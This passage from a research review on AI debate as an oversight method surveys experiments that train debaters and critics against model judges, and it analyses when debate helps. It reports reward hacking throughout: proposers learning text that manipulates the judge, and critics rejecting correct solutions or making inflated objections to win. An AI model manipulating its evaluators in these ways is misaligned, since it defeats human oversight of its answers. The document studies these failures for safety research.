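Without the critic, this is reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), which works like RLHF but uses a model to score the answers. Without a critique, the judge might miss the double counting and accept 53 in six of eight votes. The proposer's reward would then be only 0.125 higher for a right answer than for a wrong one, compared with 0.625 higher in the debate.

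The proposer may also learn to win votes in ways unrelated to the answer. This is called reward hacking, in which the reward rises while the answers stay the same or get worse.

### Self-play training with a hidden story

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained debaters on the QuALITY stories. Their judge, a fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo, saw only the passages that the debaters quoted. They report that an earlier attempt at Anthropic to train debaters had not made judges significantly more accurate.

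The debaters were copies of Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model. The researchers first trained the model on transcripts of earlier debates, then had it debate copies of itself. At each turn, the model wrote two speeches for the same side, and the researchers estimated how confident the judge would be in that side after each one. They then trained the model to prefer the speech with the higher estimate.

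On 433 test questions, the judge was 4 percentage points (about 17 questions) more accurate with the fully trained debaters than with debaters that had only learned from transcripts (p < 10⁻⁶). A test comparing one verdict per question with each set of debaters would give a p-value of about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, even if the only changes were 17 verdicts going from wrong to right. The reported p-value must therefore be based on more data, such as repeated debates or results from other stages of training.

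Training a consultant did not have the same effect. The judge sided with the consultant 36% of the time before training and 50% after, but became no more accurate. The consultant's methods also seem to have suited the training judge in particular. Consultants' win rates with that judge and with an untrained GPT-4o had a correlation of 0.51, compared with 0.98 for debaters.

The judge's accuracy, averaged over the stages of training, was 77% with debate, 68% with a single consultant, and 75% with two consultants who argued for opposite answers without seeing each other's speeches. Most of debate's advantage over a single consultant therefore came from the judge reading both sides rather than from the debaters' replies to each other.

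The trained debaters also quoted 96% more words from the story, so the judge may have improved because it saw more of the text. Because the researchers assigned the answers, the experiment could not show whether training makes a model's own answers more accurate.

### Mathematics with a small judge

Two teams have since trained debaters on mathematics problems that the judge could see in full. According to Carro and colleagues' summary of the smaller project, the model became more accurate, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

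The researchers trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on the harder problems in MATH, a set of competition questions. The judge, Llama 3.1 8B, saw the problem, the proposed solution and the debate about it, but no reference answer. One version of the debate had a solution and a critique, and the other added a rebuttal and a final speech by the critic. The researchers compared both versions with training the proposer alone on the judge's verdicts, and with training it on the reference answers.

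Accuracy on new problems rose with every method. Both debate versions scored higher than the proposer trained alone but lower than the one trained on reference answers. These results come from a single random seed, so they do not show how much of the difference was due to chance. When Qwen3-30B-A3B was also the judge, the methods did not clearly differ. That judge could already classify almost all of the solutions correctly, so a critic could add little.

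In the four-speech version, the small judge's verdicts became much less accurate after the first 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic earned its reward by getting solutions rejected, right or wrong, and it spoke last. The stronger judge's verdicts worsened in the same way, but more slowly. The proposer's accuracy still kept rising, which is possible as long as correct solutions do better than wrong ones.

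The researchers spent more effort on the prompts for debate than on those for the proposer alone, which may have favoured debate. They also did not test an untrained critic, so the gain could come from having any critic, trained or not. Kenton and colleagues add that the model could already solve most of these problems. They think this is why the team limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens, which made the task artificially hard.

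### A direct comparison with AI feedback

Kenton and colleagues used harder problems, similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong secondary-school students. They trained a model of about the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. The judge saw the question, the solution and the critique, but not the debaters' private reasoning or the reference answer.

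The judge could solve 66.7% of the test problems by itself. The model started slightly below this level and soon passed it, so the gap in their ability to solve these problems developed during training.

| Source of the reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy | Lower end of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge reading the solution alone | 3 | 72.6% | 71.7% |
| Judge reading the solution and a critique | 4 | 74.7% | 73.7% |
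| Reference answers | 1 | 77.3% | 75.9% |

Debate training gained 2.1 points over ordinary AI feedback. Kenton and colleagues express this as a share of the gap between AI feedback and training on reference answers:

(74.74 − 72.63) ÷ (77.30 − 72.63) ≈ 45%.

This share is uncertain because the ceiling comes from one run. If the true ceiling were a point higher or lower, the share would be 37% or 57%, respectively.

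Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87% probability that debate had the higher peak. Their intervals imply a gain of about 0.7 to 3.5 points. But they acknowledge that this is overconfident, because they counted several attempts at the same problem as independent. If the attempts carried only a quarter of the assumed information, the margin of error would double and the interval would include zero.

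The choice of peak may also favour debate slightly. The researchers used the same test results to pick each run's best point and to report its accuracy there. A run that stays near its best level for a long time has more chances of a lucky high score than one that peaks briefly.

### Reward rising while accuracy falls

The two methods differed more after accuracy peaked. With AI feedback alone, the model's accuracy fell while the judge's reward kept rising, whereas with debate, accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training and stayed there. Kenton and colleagues consider this stability more important than the two-point gain. On a task without reference answers, a developer could not see when accuracy had peaked, so they would not know when to stop training.

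They measure reward hacking by the decline in the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which compares the judge's verdicts with the truth. Let a be the number of right solutions the judge accepts, b the wrong ones it accepts, c the right ones it rejects and d the wrong ones it rejects. Then

MCC = (ad − bc) ÷ √((a + b)(a + c)(d + b)(d + c)).

An MCC of 1 means every verdict is correct, and 0 means the verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are right, and the judge accepts 65 of those and 10 of the 30 wrong ones. Its MCC is 0.63. If the proposer then learns to be more persuasive without getting better at mathematics, the judge might accept 69 right solutions and 25 wrong ones. The share it accepts rises from 75% to 94%, but its MCC falls to 0.29.

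The judge's Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) fell steadily with AI feedback alone, and debate delayed the decline considerably. Without a critic, about 90% of solutions contained one kind of text meant to manipulate the judge by the time training was 30% complete, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Late in debate training, the proposer still took mathematical shortcuts but did not manipulate the judge in the same way.

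A published example shows how a critic can help. The problem reduces to minimizing the product of two sums, the sum of three positive numbers and the sum of their reciprocals, when the three numbers multiply to 1 and the two sums add up to 8. The proposer assumed that one of the sums could be as low as about 3.62, which would make the product 15.86. The critic replied in under 100 words that no three such numbers have that sum, because the cubic equation they would have to satisfy has only one real root. The critic was right, and the judge rejected the solution. Neither sum can go below about 3.81, so the true minimum is about 15.97.

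The judge has to rule on the final answer, which can be right even when a step in the solution is wrong, as in Elasky and colleagues' mathematics debates. Kenton and colleagues point out that a judge who accepts the critic's objection may therefore have to solve the problem instead of checking one small step.

### Limits on the critic

Kenton and colleagues got these results only by limiting the critic to 50, 100 or 150 words. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton say that the model's accuracy then collapsed. The researchers now think that debate training will probably lead debaters to exploit the judge unless something restricts them.

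A word limit may also stop the critic from explaining a subtle mistake. Even with the limits, critics often overstated their case or made trivial objections. One of the two prompts told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but late in training the critic rarely did, because it earned more reward by attacking them.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept that the critic may lie, comparing it to a defence lawyer who argues as strongly as possible whatever the truth. They keep only the proposer's first answer after training. This approach is reasonable if false criticism affects right and wrong solutions about equally, but if it is most effective against unusual but correct solutions, training would discourage them.

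The judge may also limit how much a critic can help. In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues used the reference answers to train critics on a fixed set of solutions. A critic rewarded for classifying the solutions itself learned to do so fairly well, but one rewarded for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge's votes were too noisy or the judge seldom changed its verdict.

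Rebuttals helped when the judge was weaker. Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning privately and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The judge's MCC held up best when the proposer could reply to the critic, less well with a critique alone, and worst with no critic. With the rebuttal, the proposer became almost as accurate as it had with the normal judge and no rebuttal. Adding a rebuttal to training brought no further benefit with the normal judge, and later speeches had seldom made a difference in studies of untrained debaters.

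In another test, the researchers told the proposer to give convincing wrong answers. Training overcame this instruction with or without a critic, and accuracy peaked at about the same level as before. Winning by solving the problem was apparently easier for the model than winning by defending a mistake. Kenton and colleagues call this a mild test, since an instruction is probably easier to override than dishonest behaviour learned in earlier training.

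### Whether the critic needs training

If a prompted critic worked as well as a trained one, developers could avoid most of the difficulty of training two opponents. There is conflicting evidence on whether it does. Kenton and colleagues report that preliminary runs with fixed critics did no better than AI feedback alone, and conclude that the critic must learn alongside the proposer.

In *Debate with self play best of n optimization*, researchers at Arcadia Alignment found no clear benefit from improving the critic. As a cheaper stand-in for training, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, then picked those that did best with a weaker judge. The 28 problems covered programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs, and the judge could see each problem in full.

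On the programming problems, accuracy fell when the researchers picked the solutions that the judge rated highest, as in reward hacking. Adding ordinary critiques prevented the fall, and picking the most damaging critiques made no significant difference. The researchers also compared debate with giving the proposer extra reasoning. Debate did better on programming and puzzles, but extra reasoning did better on proofs.

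The two results may be compatible. Picking from a fixed set of solutions can't reveal a trick that a proposer learns on one problem and applies to all the others. Kenton and colleagues suspect that such tricks carry over between problems more easily than mathematical skill does. A fixed critic could be good enough at first and then fail once the proposer has learned to get around it. Testing this would take full training runs, some with the critic fixed and others with the same critic trained.

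### Training without an information gap

Kenton and colleagues' results are the best evidence so far that debate training can help when the judge has the same information as the debaters. The judge saw the whole problem, so the critic could not help by quoting text the judge couldn't see. It remains uncertain how much of the benefit came from the debate itself.

The most important missing control is a slower run with AI feedback alone. For debate, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the model, to a quarter of its usual value, and only about half of each batch trained the proposer's solutions. If progress is roughly proportional to both, the proposer moved about an eighth as far per step as it did with AI feedback alone. Slower training could by itself delay reward hacking and make accuracy look more stable. It would explain the higher peak less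 easily, although a lower learning rate sometimes improves final accuracy too. Training with AI feedback alone at the lower rate, for long enough to make up the difference, would show whether slower training explains these results.

The proposer and critic were also the same model, so practice at finding mistakes might have made it better at mathematics whether or not the critiques helped the judge. To test this, researchers could train the model in both roles but hide the critiques from the judge when it scores the solutions.

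Debate also brings a second, stronger model into the judging, while the baseline relies on the weak judge alone. Kenton and colleagues also tried showing the judge two solutions side by side and having the proposer number its steps, but both did worse than the baseline. They did not test a critique written by a copy of the judge. If such a critique helped as much, the benefit would come from a second look at the solution rather than from the critic's greater ability.

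Debate training can also fail. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained 1-billion-parameter models on a different form of debate about the QuALITY stories, and the models learned uninformative or exploitative strategies. Models that small may be too weak to debate. Nobody has yet repeated Kenton and colleagues' comparison using a judge from another developer, or on tasks such as open-ended research, where there is no answer key and a persuasive mistake may be harder to recognise.

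## How much of debate's gain comes from hidden information

Debate training gained about two points on mathematics problems that the judge could read in full, while debates about stories that the judge could not see gained about 28. The table lists these with the other main results, each compared where possible with the same judge answering alone.

| Experiment | What the judge could see | Capability gap | Baseline | Gain from debate |
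|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues, model judge | Quotations from a hidden story | None | Same judge without the story | +27.6 points |
| Khan and colleagues, human judges | Quotations from a hidden story | People judging GPT-4-Turbo | People without the story | +28 points |
| Michael and colleagues | Quotations from a hidden story | Little, with people in every role | Judges' starting point, near 50% | About +34 points |
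| Kenton and colleagues (2024), articles | Quotations from a hidden article | None to large | Same judge without the article | Gain for three judges of four |
| Rahman and colleagues | Citations to web pages they could not open | People judging GPT-4o | Judges' own first answers | +7 points |
| Parrish and colleagues, single-turn | The story for 90 seconds | None | The story alone | +1 to +5 points (+4 to +10 with snippets only) |
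| Parrish and colleagues, two-turn | The story for up to five minutes | None | The story and snippets | −1 to −3 points |
| Carro and colleagues, people | The claims, but no reference works | People judging Claude Opus 4.5 | Judges' own first answers | +10 points |
| Carro and colleagues, models | The claims | Small to large | Judges' own first answers | −25 to +6 points |
| Khan and colleagues, ten benchmarks | The whole question | None | Best of four prompts | Loss on nine of ten |
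| Kenton and colleagues (2024), text only | The whole question | None to large | Same judge alone | One judge gained, one did not change, two lost |
| LessWrong study of trained judges | The whole question | GPT-4o debating before weaker judges | Judge trained without debates | +4 to +7 points |
| Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues | The whole question | Stronger debaters | Same judge alone | About +4 points |
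| Elasky and colleagues | The problem and a proposed solution | Stronger critic | Same judge without the critic | +15 to +19 in three pairs, 0 to +1 in two (macro-F1) |
| Kenton and colleagues (2026), training | The problem and a proposed solution | Model overtook the judge in training | Training without a critic | +2.1 points in the model's own accuracy |

Elasky and colleagues note that in earlier experiments, debate's advantage weakened once judges could see the passage. They take this as a sign that some of the gains came from finding evidence rather than from checking answers better. A stronger claim is that debate mostly passes on evidence the judge lacks and does little for a judge who already has it. Testing this claim requires defining what the judge lacks.

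### An upper limit on what arguments can add

Let A be the right answer and E everything the judge has seen or remembers that bears on it. Let K be whatever else the debaters know, and T the arguments they write. Then, for a judge who draws every conclusion that E supports,

I(A;T|E) ≤ I(A;K|E).

The left side is how much reading the arguments reduces such a judge's uncertainty about the answer, on average. The right side is how much learning everything the debaters know would reduce it. Both are in bits, and a question with two equally likely answers starts with one bit of uncertainty.

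The inequality follows from how debaters produce arguments. They write T from E and K, with some random variation in wording. For someone who already has both E and K, the arguments therefore add nothing about A, so I(A;T|E,K) = 0. Arguments and private knowledge together must be worth at least as much as arguments alone, which gives

I(A;T|E) ≤ I(A;K|E) + I(A;T|E,K) = I(A;K|E).

This is a form of the data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory. If K adds nothing to E, no argument can help an ideal judge. Any gain from debate must then be due to the judge's limits.

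The random variation must be unrelated to the right answer, and careless experimenters can break this condition. Khan and colleagues warn that giving the two sides different prompts may make the debaters behave in subtly different ways and so leak the answer to the judge, in which case K includes the right answer.

When the story is hidden from the judge, K contains the story, and the limit can be as high as one bit. When the judge can open the story, E contains it too, so K adds almost nothing. K also adds almost nothing in mathematics and logic, where the answer follows from the question.

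Facts that a debater remembers count as K if the judge does not know them, so debates on general knowledge can work by passing on private information even when no document is hidden. Carro and colleagues found that people who started with less confidence gained about four points more than the others. This would be expected if the debaters were filling in missing facts, but the difference was not significant.

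The inequality gives a ceiling, and debates may fall well short of it. Michael and colleagues say they have not shown that debate extracts all of the debaters' knowledge. One can estimate the shortfall for Khan and colleagues' model judge. If a judge is right with probability p, and equally often for each of two answers, the verdict carries

1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits about the right answer. That is 0.20 bits at the 75.6% the judge scored after debate and 0.62 bits at the 92.5% it scored with the full story. Debate recovered 62% of the gap in accuracy but only about a third of the information, because the first few points above chance carry very little.

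### Arguments as a substitute for the judge's own work

No real judge draws every conclusion the evidence supports. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of encrypted messages about an opponent's plans. A reader with unlimited computing power could work out the plans from the messages. A person who cannot break the code learns nothing from them until a codebreaker decrypts them, even though decryption uses only what was already in the messages.

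The paper therefore measures information relative to the prediction methods someone can use. By this measure, computation can create usable information, so the data processing inequality fails. *Data Checklist* (2024) describes the same effect as making existing information easier to use, without creating any new information. The original inequality therefore still holds for an ideal reasoner.

For a judge limited to a set of methods J, the value of a debate is

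H_J(A|E) − H_J(A|E,T),

where H_J is the uncertainty left after the best prediction those methods allow. This can be well above zero when K adds nothing, as when a critic works through a cubic equation that the judge could not have solved. In principle it is never negative, since the best method available could ignore the debate. Real judges do not always use their best method, which is how Gemma 7B ended up less accurate after debates than before them.

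In theory, debate can also save a judge a great deal of work. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) studies the smallest number of bits a judge has to inspect to decide a debate correctly. If a circuit of s logic gates can compute the answer, the judge needs at most log₂ s + 3 bits, or about 23 bits for a million gates. A judge with enough time could evaluate the whole circuit alone, so the debate saves effort without supplying any missing evidence. The result applies to ideal debaters and is little evidence of how well current models would choose those 23 bits.

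In an experiment by Carro and colleagues, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro judges with no assigned beliefs scored 86% and 92% before any debate, so they already knew most of the facts. Assigning them general beliefs cut the accuracy of their first answers to 53.8% and 50.3%, which rose to 60.9% and 60.1% after the debates. The debates seem to have led the judges to use what they knew, although the effect may not extend to mistakes that a model makes by itself.

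### Finding the passage and recognising it

Suppose that one passage settles a question with two possible answers. Let f be the chance that the judge looks at this passage, and r the chance that a judge who looks at it recognises what it means. If the judge does both, the answer is right, and otherwise the judge guesses. Accuracy is then

fr + (1 − fr)/2 = 1/2 + fr/2.

Suppose a judge has an 80% chance of understanding the decisive passage if they read it (r = 0.8), but the document is too long to read in the time allowed, so they have only a 20% chance of reaching that passage (f = 0.2). If they otherwise guess, their accuracy is 58%. If a debater points to the passage and the judge always looks, f rises to 1 and accuracy to 90%, even though the judge had the whole document and the debater told them nothing that was not in it. With r = 0, accuracy stays at 50% whatever f is, as when a debater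 points to the decisive line of a proof that the judge cannot follow.

When the text is hidden, f depends on whether the debaters quote the decisive passage. Khan and colleagues' model judge scored 92.5% with the story (fr = 0.85) and 75.6% after debate (fr = 0.51). If r was the same in both cases, the judge saw the passage about 60% as often in debates as with the whole story. But the judge did better with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments, so the arguments probably lowered r. If so, the debaters must have found the passage more often than the 60% estimate implies.

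Other results suggest that arguments can lower r. In Khan and colleagues' longer debates, GPT-3.5-Turbo judged significantly less accurately after the second round. Their model judges also favoured longer arguments, even when these were worse, and sometimes believed quotations marked as unverified. Parrish and colleagues' human judges could open the story. The snippets raised their accuracy but the arguments did not, as one would expect if the snippets raised f and the arguments did not raise r.

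A critic of visible work can raise both f and r. Claude Opus reviewed transcripts for Elasky and colleagues and found that judges of code mostly went wrong by taking shortcuts, while judges of puzzles mostly went wrong by adopting the proposer's account of the rule. A judge who takes shortcuts never reaches the input on which the program fails, so f is low, and a critic can raise it by naming that input. A judge who has accepted the proposer's rule can look straight at a grid that contradicts it and not notice. A critic may raise r by suggesting another rule.

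### Other explanations for the weak results

The gains on shared questions may be small because the questions were too easy, rather than because no evidence was hidden. If a debate corrects half of a judge's mistakes and causes no new ones, a judge who starts at 50% gains 25 points and a judge who starts at 90% gains 5. Comparing gains in points therefore favours debates about hidden stories, where unaided judges start near 50%. It is fairer to compare the share of mistakes that debate removes.

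| Judge | Source hidden? | Mistakes before or without debate | Mistakes after debate | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo, stories | Yes | 52.0% | 24.4% | 53% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, puzzles | No | 24.1% | 8.3% | 66% |
| Opus 4.5, puzzles | No | 37.0% | 19.3% | 48% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, code | No | 21.7% | 12.1% | 44% |
| GPT-5.2, little-known technology | No | 15.2% | 9.6% | 37% |
| GPT-4o mini, trained, MMLU-Pro | No | 27.0% | 20.8% | 23% |
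| People, little-known technology | No | 51.5% | 41.4% | 20% |

By this measure, the best results with nothing hidden are about as good as the best-known result with a model judge and a hidden story. But the table includes only the successes and leaves out the judges who made more mistakes after debate. Easy questions explain why a gain is small, but they can help explain a loss only because the judge starts with more right answers that it could abandon.

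Questions can also be too hard. GPT-4's debaters did not know enough to argue well about GPQA's science questions, and Jiang and colleagues' judges did no better than chance on questions on which two strong models disagreed. In these cases K contains little about the answer, and the debaters' reasoning is not good enough to make up for it. Debate needs questions that the debaters can answer and the judge cannot, and benchmarks seldom contain many of these for a given pair of models.

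If judges ignored the transcript, that could explain why debate didn't help, but not why Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse with it. Ignoring the transcript also fits fairly well with the idea that debate's gain comes from hidden evidence, because a judge that already has grounds for an answer has less need of the debate.

Lack of training is a better explanation, since the LessWrong study found gains only after training its judges. However, the same untrained Gemini 1.5 Pro did better with debates about hidden articles and worse with debates about shared questions, so lack of training alone cannot explain the difference. It may lower a judge's score by a few points in every debate, which would be easy to miss beside a gain of 28 points but enough to cancel a gain of three.

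Training also helped judges that could not read the story. Khan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo on 569 examples from Michael and colleagues' debates between people, after which it judged as well as Claude 2.1. This worked only when the model was trained to give the correct answer and nothing else. Training it to imitate the human judges' written reasoning made it worse.

Concessions make debate look better than it is, so they cannot explain why it did badly. They also complicate the idea of passing on evidence, because a stronger model's opinion is itself part of K. On a mathematics problem, an ideal reasoner gains nothing from that opinion because it can work out the answer itself, but a weak judge can gain a lot by detecting the opinion and deferring to it.

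Many of debate's victories over consultancy come from weak baselines. Comparisons with direct answering avoid those baselines, but direct answering is also a weak baseline when the text is hidden, because the judge has almost nothing to go on. Khan and colleagues' model judge scored 27.6 points higher with debate than when it answered without the story, but 16.9 points lower than when it was given the story. On shared questions, where the unaided judge already has the debaters' material, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro also did worse with debate than alone. So when the judge was the same model as the debaters, debate usually did worse than direct answering with the same material, whether or not the experimenters had hidden a text from the judge in the debate.

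Much of the difference between questions with hidden information and those with shared information therefore comes from what the unaided judge is allowed to see. The paired GPQA tasks are consistent with this too, although their hidden explanation gave the debaters the answer as well as evidence for it.

### Hidden text as a test bed

For stories, hidden information accounts for nearly all of the measured gain with a model judge. The judge was more accurate with quotations alone than with full debates, and more accurate still with the story alone. When Arnesen and colleagues trained debaters to win, accuracy rose, but the debaters also quoted nearly twice as much text. For facts recalled from memory, nobody has measured how much of the gain comes from the facts and how much from the reasoning about them. For code and puzzles, missing evidence cannot explain the gains, because the judge had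 the whole problem. Debate mostly passed on hidden evidence in the experiments that made its reputation, but this does not hold as a general rule.

Hiding the text let Khan and colleagues use the strongest available judge. Stronger judges separated good debaters from bad ones more clearly, so the researchers could tell sooner whether a change had improved the debaters. They presented greater access to information as only one of the ways future models may outdo their supervisors.

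However, the choice of questions limits what these experiments could find. They used only questions that every unhurried reader had answered correctly. This was a sensible way to get reliable answers, but it removed the questions on which someone who has read the story still needs help. Debates about the remaining questions could show a judge the evidence, but had little chance to demonstrate that debate improves the judge's reasoning about it.

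Kenton and colleagues would rather test gaps in ability than in information, but the gaps are not always large in their tasks where the judge and debaters see the same question. A judge that scores well above chance when choosing between the right answer and a random wrong one has little need for debate. Their mixed results are good evidence that using stronger models as debaters doesn't guarantee a gain, but weaker evidence about judges for whom the questions are far too hard.

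The difference between hidden and visible text also matters less when the judge has little time. Kenton and colleagues' 2026 paper lists open-ended research and summaries of long material, such as the record of a coding agent's work, among the tasks that lack answer keys. A supervisor could open the whole record and never get to the line that matters. With f = 0.02 and r = 0.8, the formula gives an accuracy of 50.8%, so an unread document is almost as useless as a hidden one. Elasky and colleagues point out that a scientific proposal may rest on an unstated causal assumption, and that a judge may find such evidence only with great effort. Michael and colleagues see debate as a way to make supervisors more attentive and efficient, a benefit that does not depend on hiding the text from them.

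Hiding a story from a judge is still not quite the same as giving a supervisor a record they haven't read, because the supervisor can open the record where a debater points and read the surrounding lines. This makes quoting out of context riskier. Judges who couldn't see the story had to rely on the opposing debater to point out missing context.

Elasky and colleagues' idea of a usable critic covers cases where the judge has the evidence but cannot use it well. For the larger Qwen pair, adding the critic's opening statement mostly affected wrong solutions, cutting the judge's acceptance of them by 35 percentage points while raising its acceptance of right ones by 1.8. For Opus 4.5, acceptance rose by 33.3 points for right solutions and 8.5 for wrong ones. In that case, the critic mainly made the judge more willing to accept answers it could not have found itself.

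Such gains could come from a higher r or from the judge deferring to the critic. Elasky and colleagues also caution that their test for a useful critic does not apply directly to debates with assigned answers, so it cannot establish why those debates so often failed.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

The missing comparison would use the same questions, judges and debaters throughout, and vary only whether the judge can open the source, how long the judge has, and whether there is a debate. To see what to look for, suppose in the formula that r = 0.8, that judges alone find the decisive passage 20% of the time when hurried and 90% of the time when not, and that debaters point to it 60% of the time, independently of whether the judge would have found it. For the last column, suppose the debate also explains the passage well enough to raise r to 0.95.

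| Source and time | No debate | Debate only points to evidence | Debate also helps reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden | 50.0% | 74.0% | 78.5% |
| Readable, little time | 58.0% | 77.2% | 82.3% |
| Readable, ample time | 86.0% | 88.4% | 95.6% |

When the source is hidden, a debate that only points to evidence gains 24 points and one that also helps with reasoning gains 28.5, so it would be hard to tell them apart from the hidden-source case alone. When judges have ample time to read the source, the gains are 2.4 and 9.6 points, so a clear gain there would be evidence that debate helps people reason. If debate helps only hurried readers, it is saving them time, and if it helps only when the source is hidden, it helps by giving judges access to evidence.

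Researchers would also need a condition in which judges see the debaters' quotations without the arguments, and ideally another in which they see passages chosen by a neutral reader. Comparing these would show whether two opponents pick better evidence than a neutral reader does, and what their arguments add. The time limit should cover reading the debate as well as the source. A 900-word transcript takes about four minutes to read at an ordinary pace, so a judge with five minutes in all would have about one left for the source. Giving extra time to judges who read debates would hide this loss of reading time.

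This experiment would be feasible with human judges. Detecting a 10-point difference between two gains with 80% power takes about 590 judgments per condition, if accuracy is around 75% and the judgments are independent. Testing three source conditions, each with no help, quotations alone or a full debate, makes nine conditions and about 5,300 judgments. Khan and colleagues collected 6,476 in their project. They had 200 suitable questions for people, each on a different story, because judges would remember a story they had already seen. If each person judged all 200 stories once, 27 people would be enough. Detecting a five-point difference would take four times as many judgments.

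For model judges, a limit on how much text they may open can replace a time limit. One judge should be the same model as the debaters, and another should be clearly weaker. Both should be able to reason before answering, so that debate doesn't help merely by supplying reasoning the judges weren't allowed to do themselves. The stories should be new so that the models can't answer from memory. Some questions should be hard enough that careful readers often get them wrong even with the text in front of them, since otherwise the bottom row has no room for improvement.

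The same design would work for science. Kenton and colleagues (2024) gave GPQA's explanations either to the debaters or to nobody, and a third version could give them to both the debaters and the judge. They also selected 2,035 MMMU image questions that come with explanations, with a similar comparison in mind. They would first need to edit the explanations to remove the conclusion but keep the facts.
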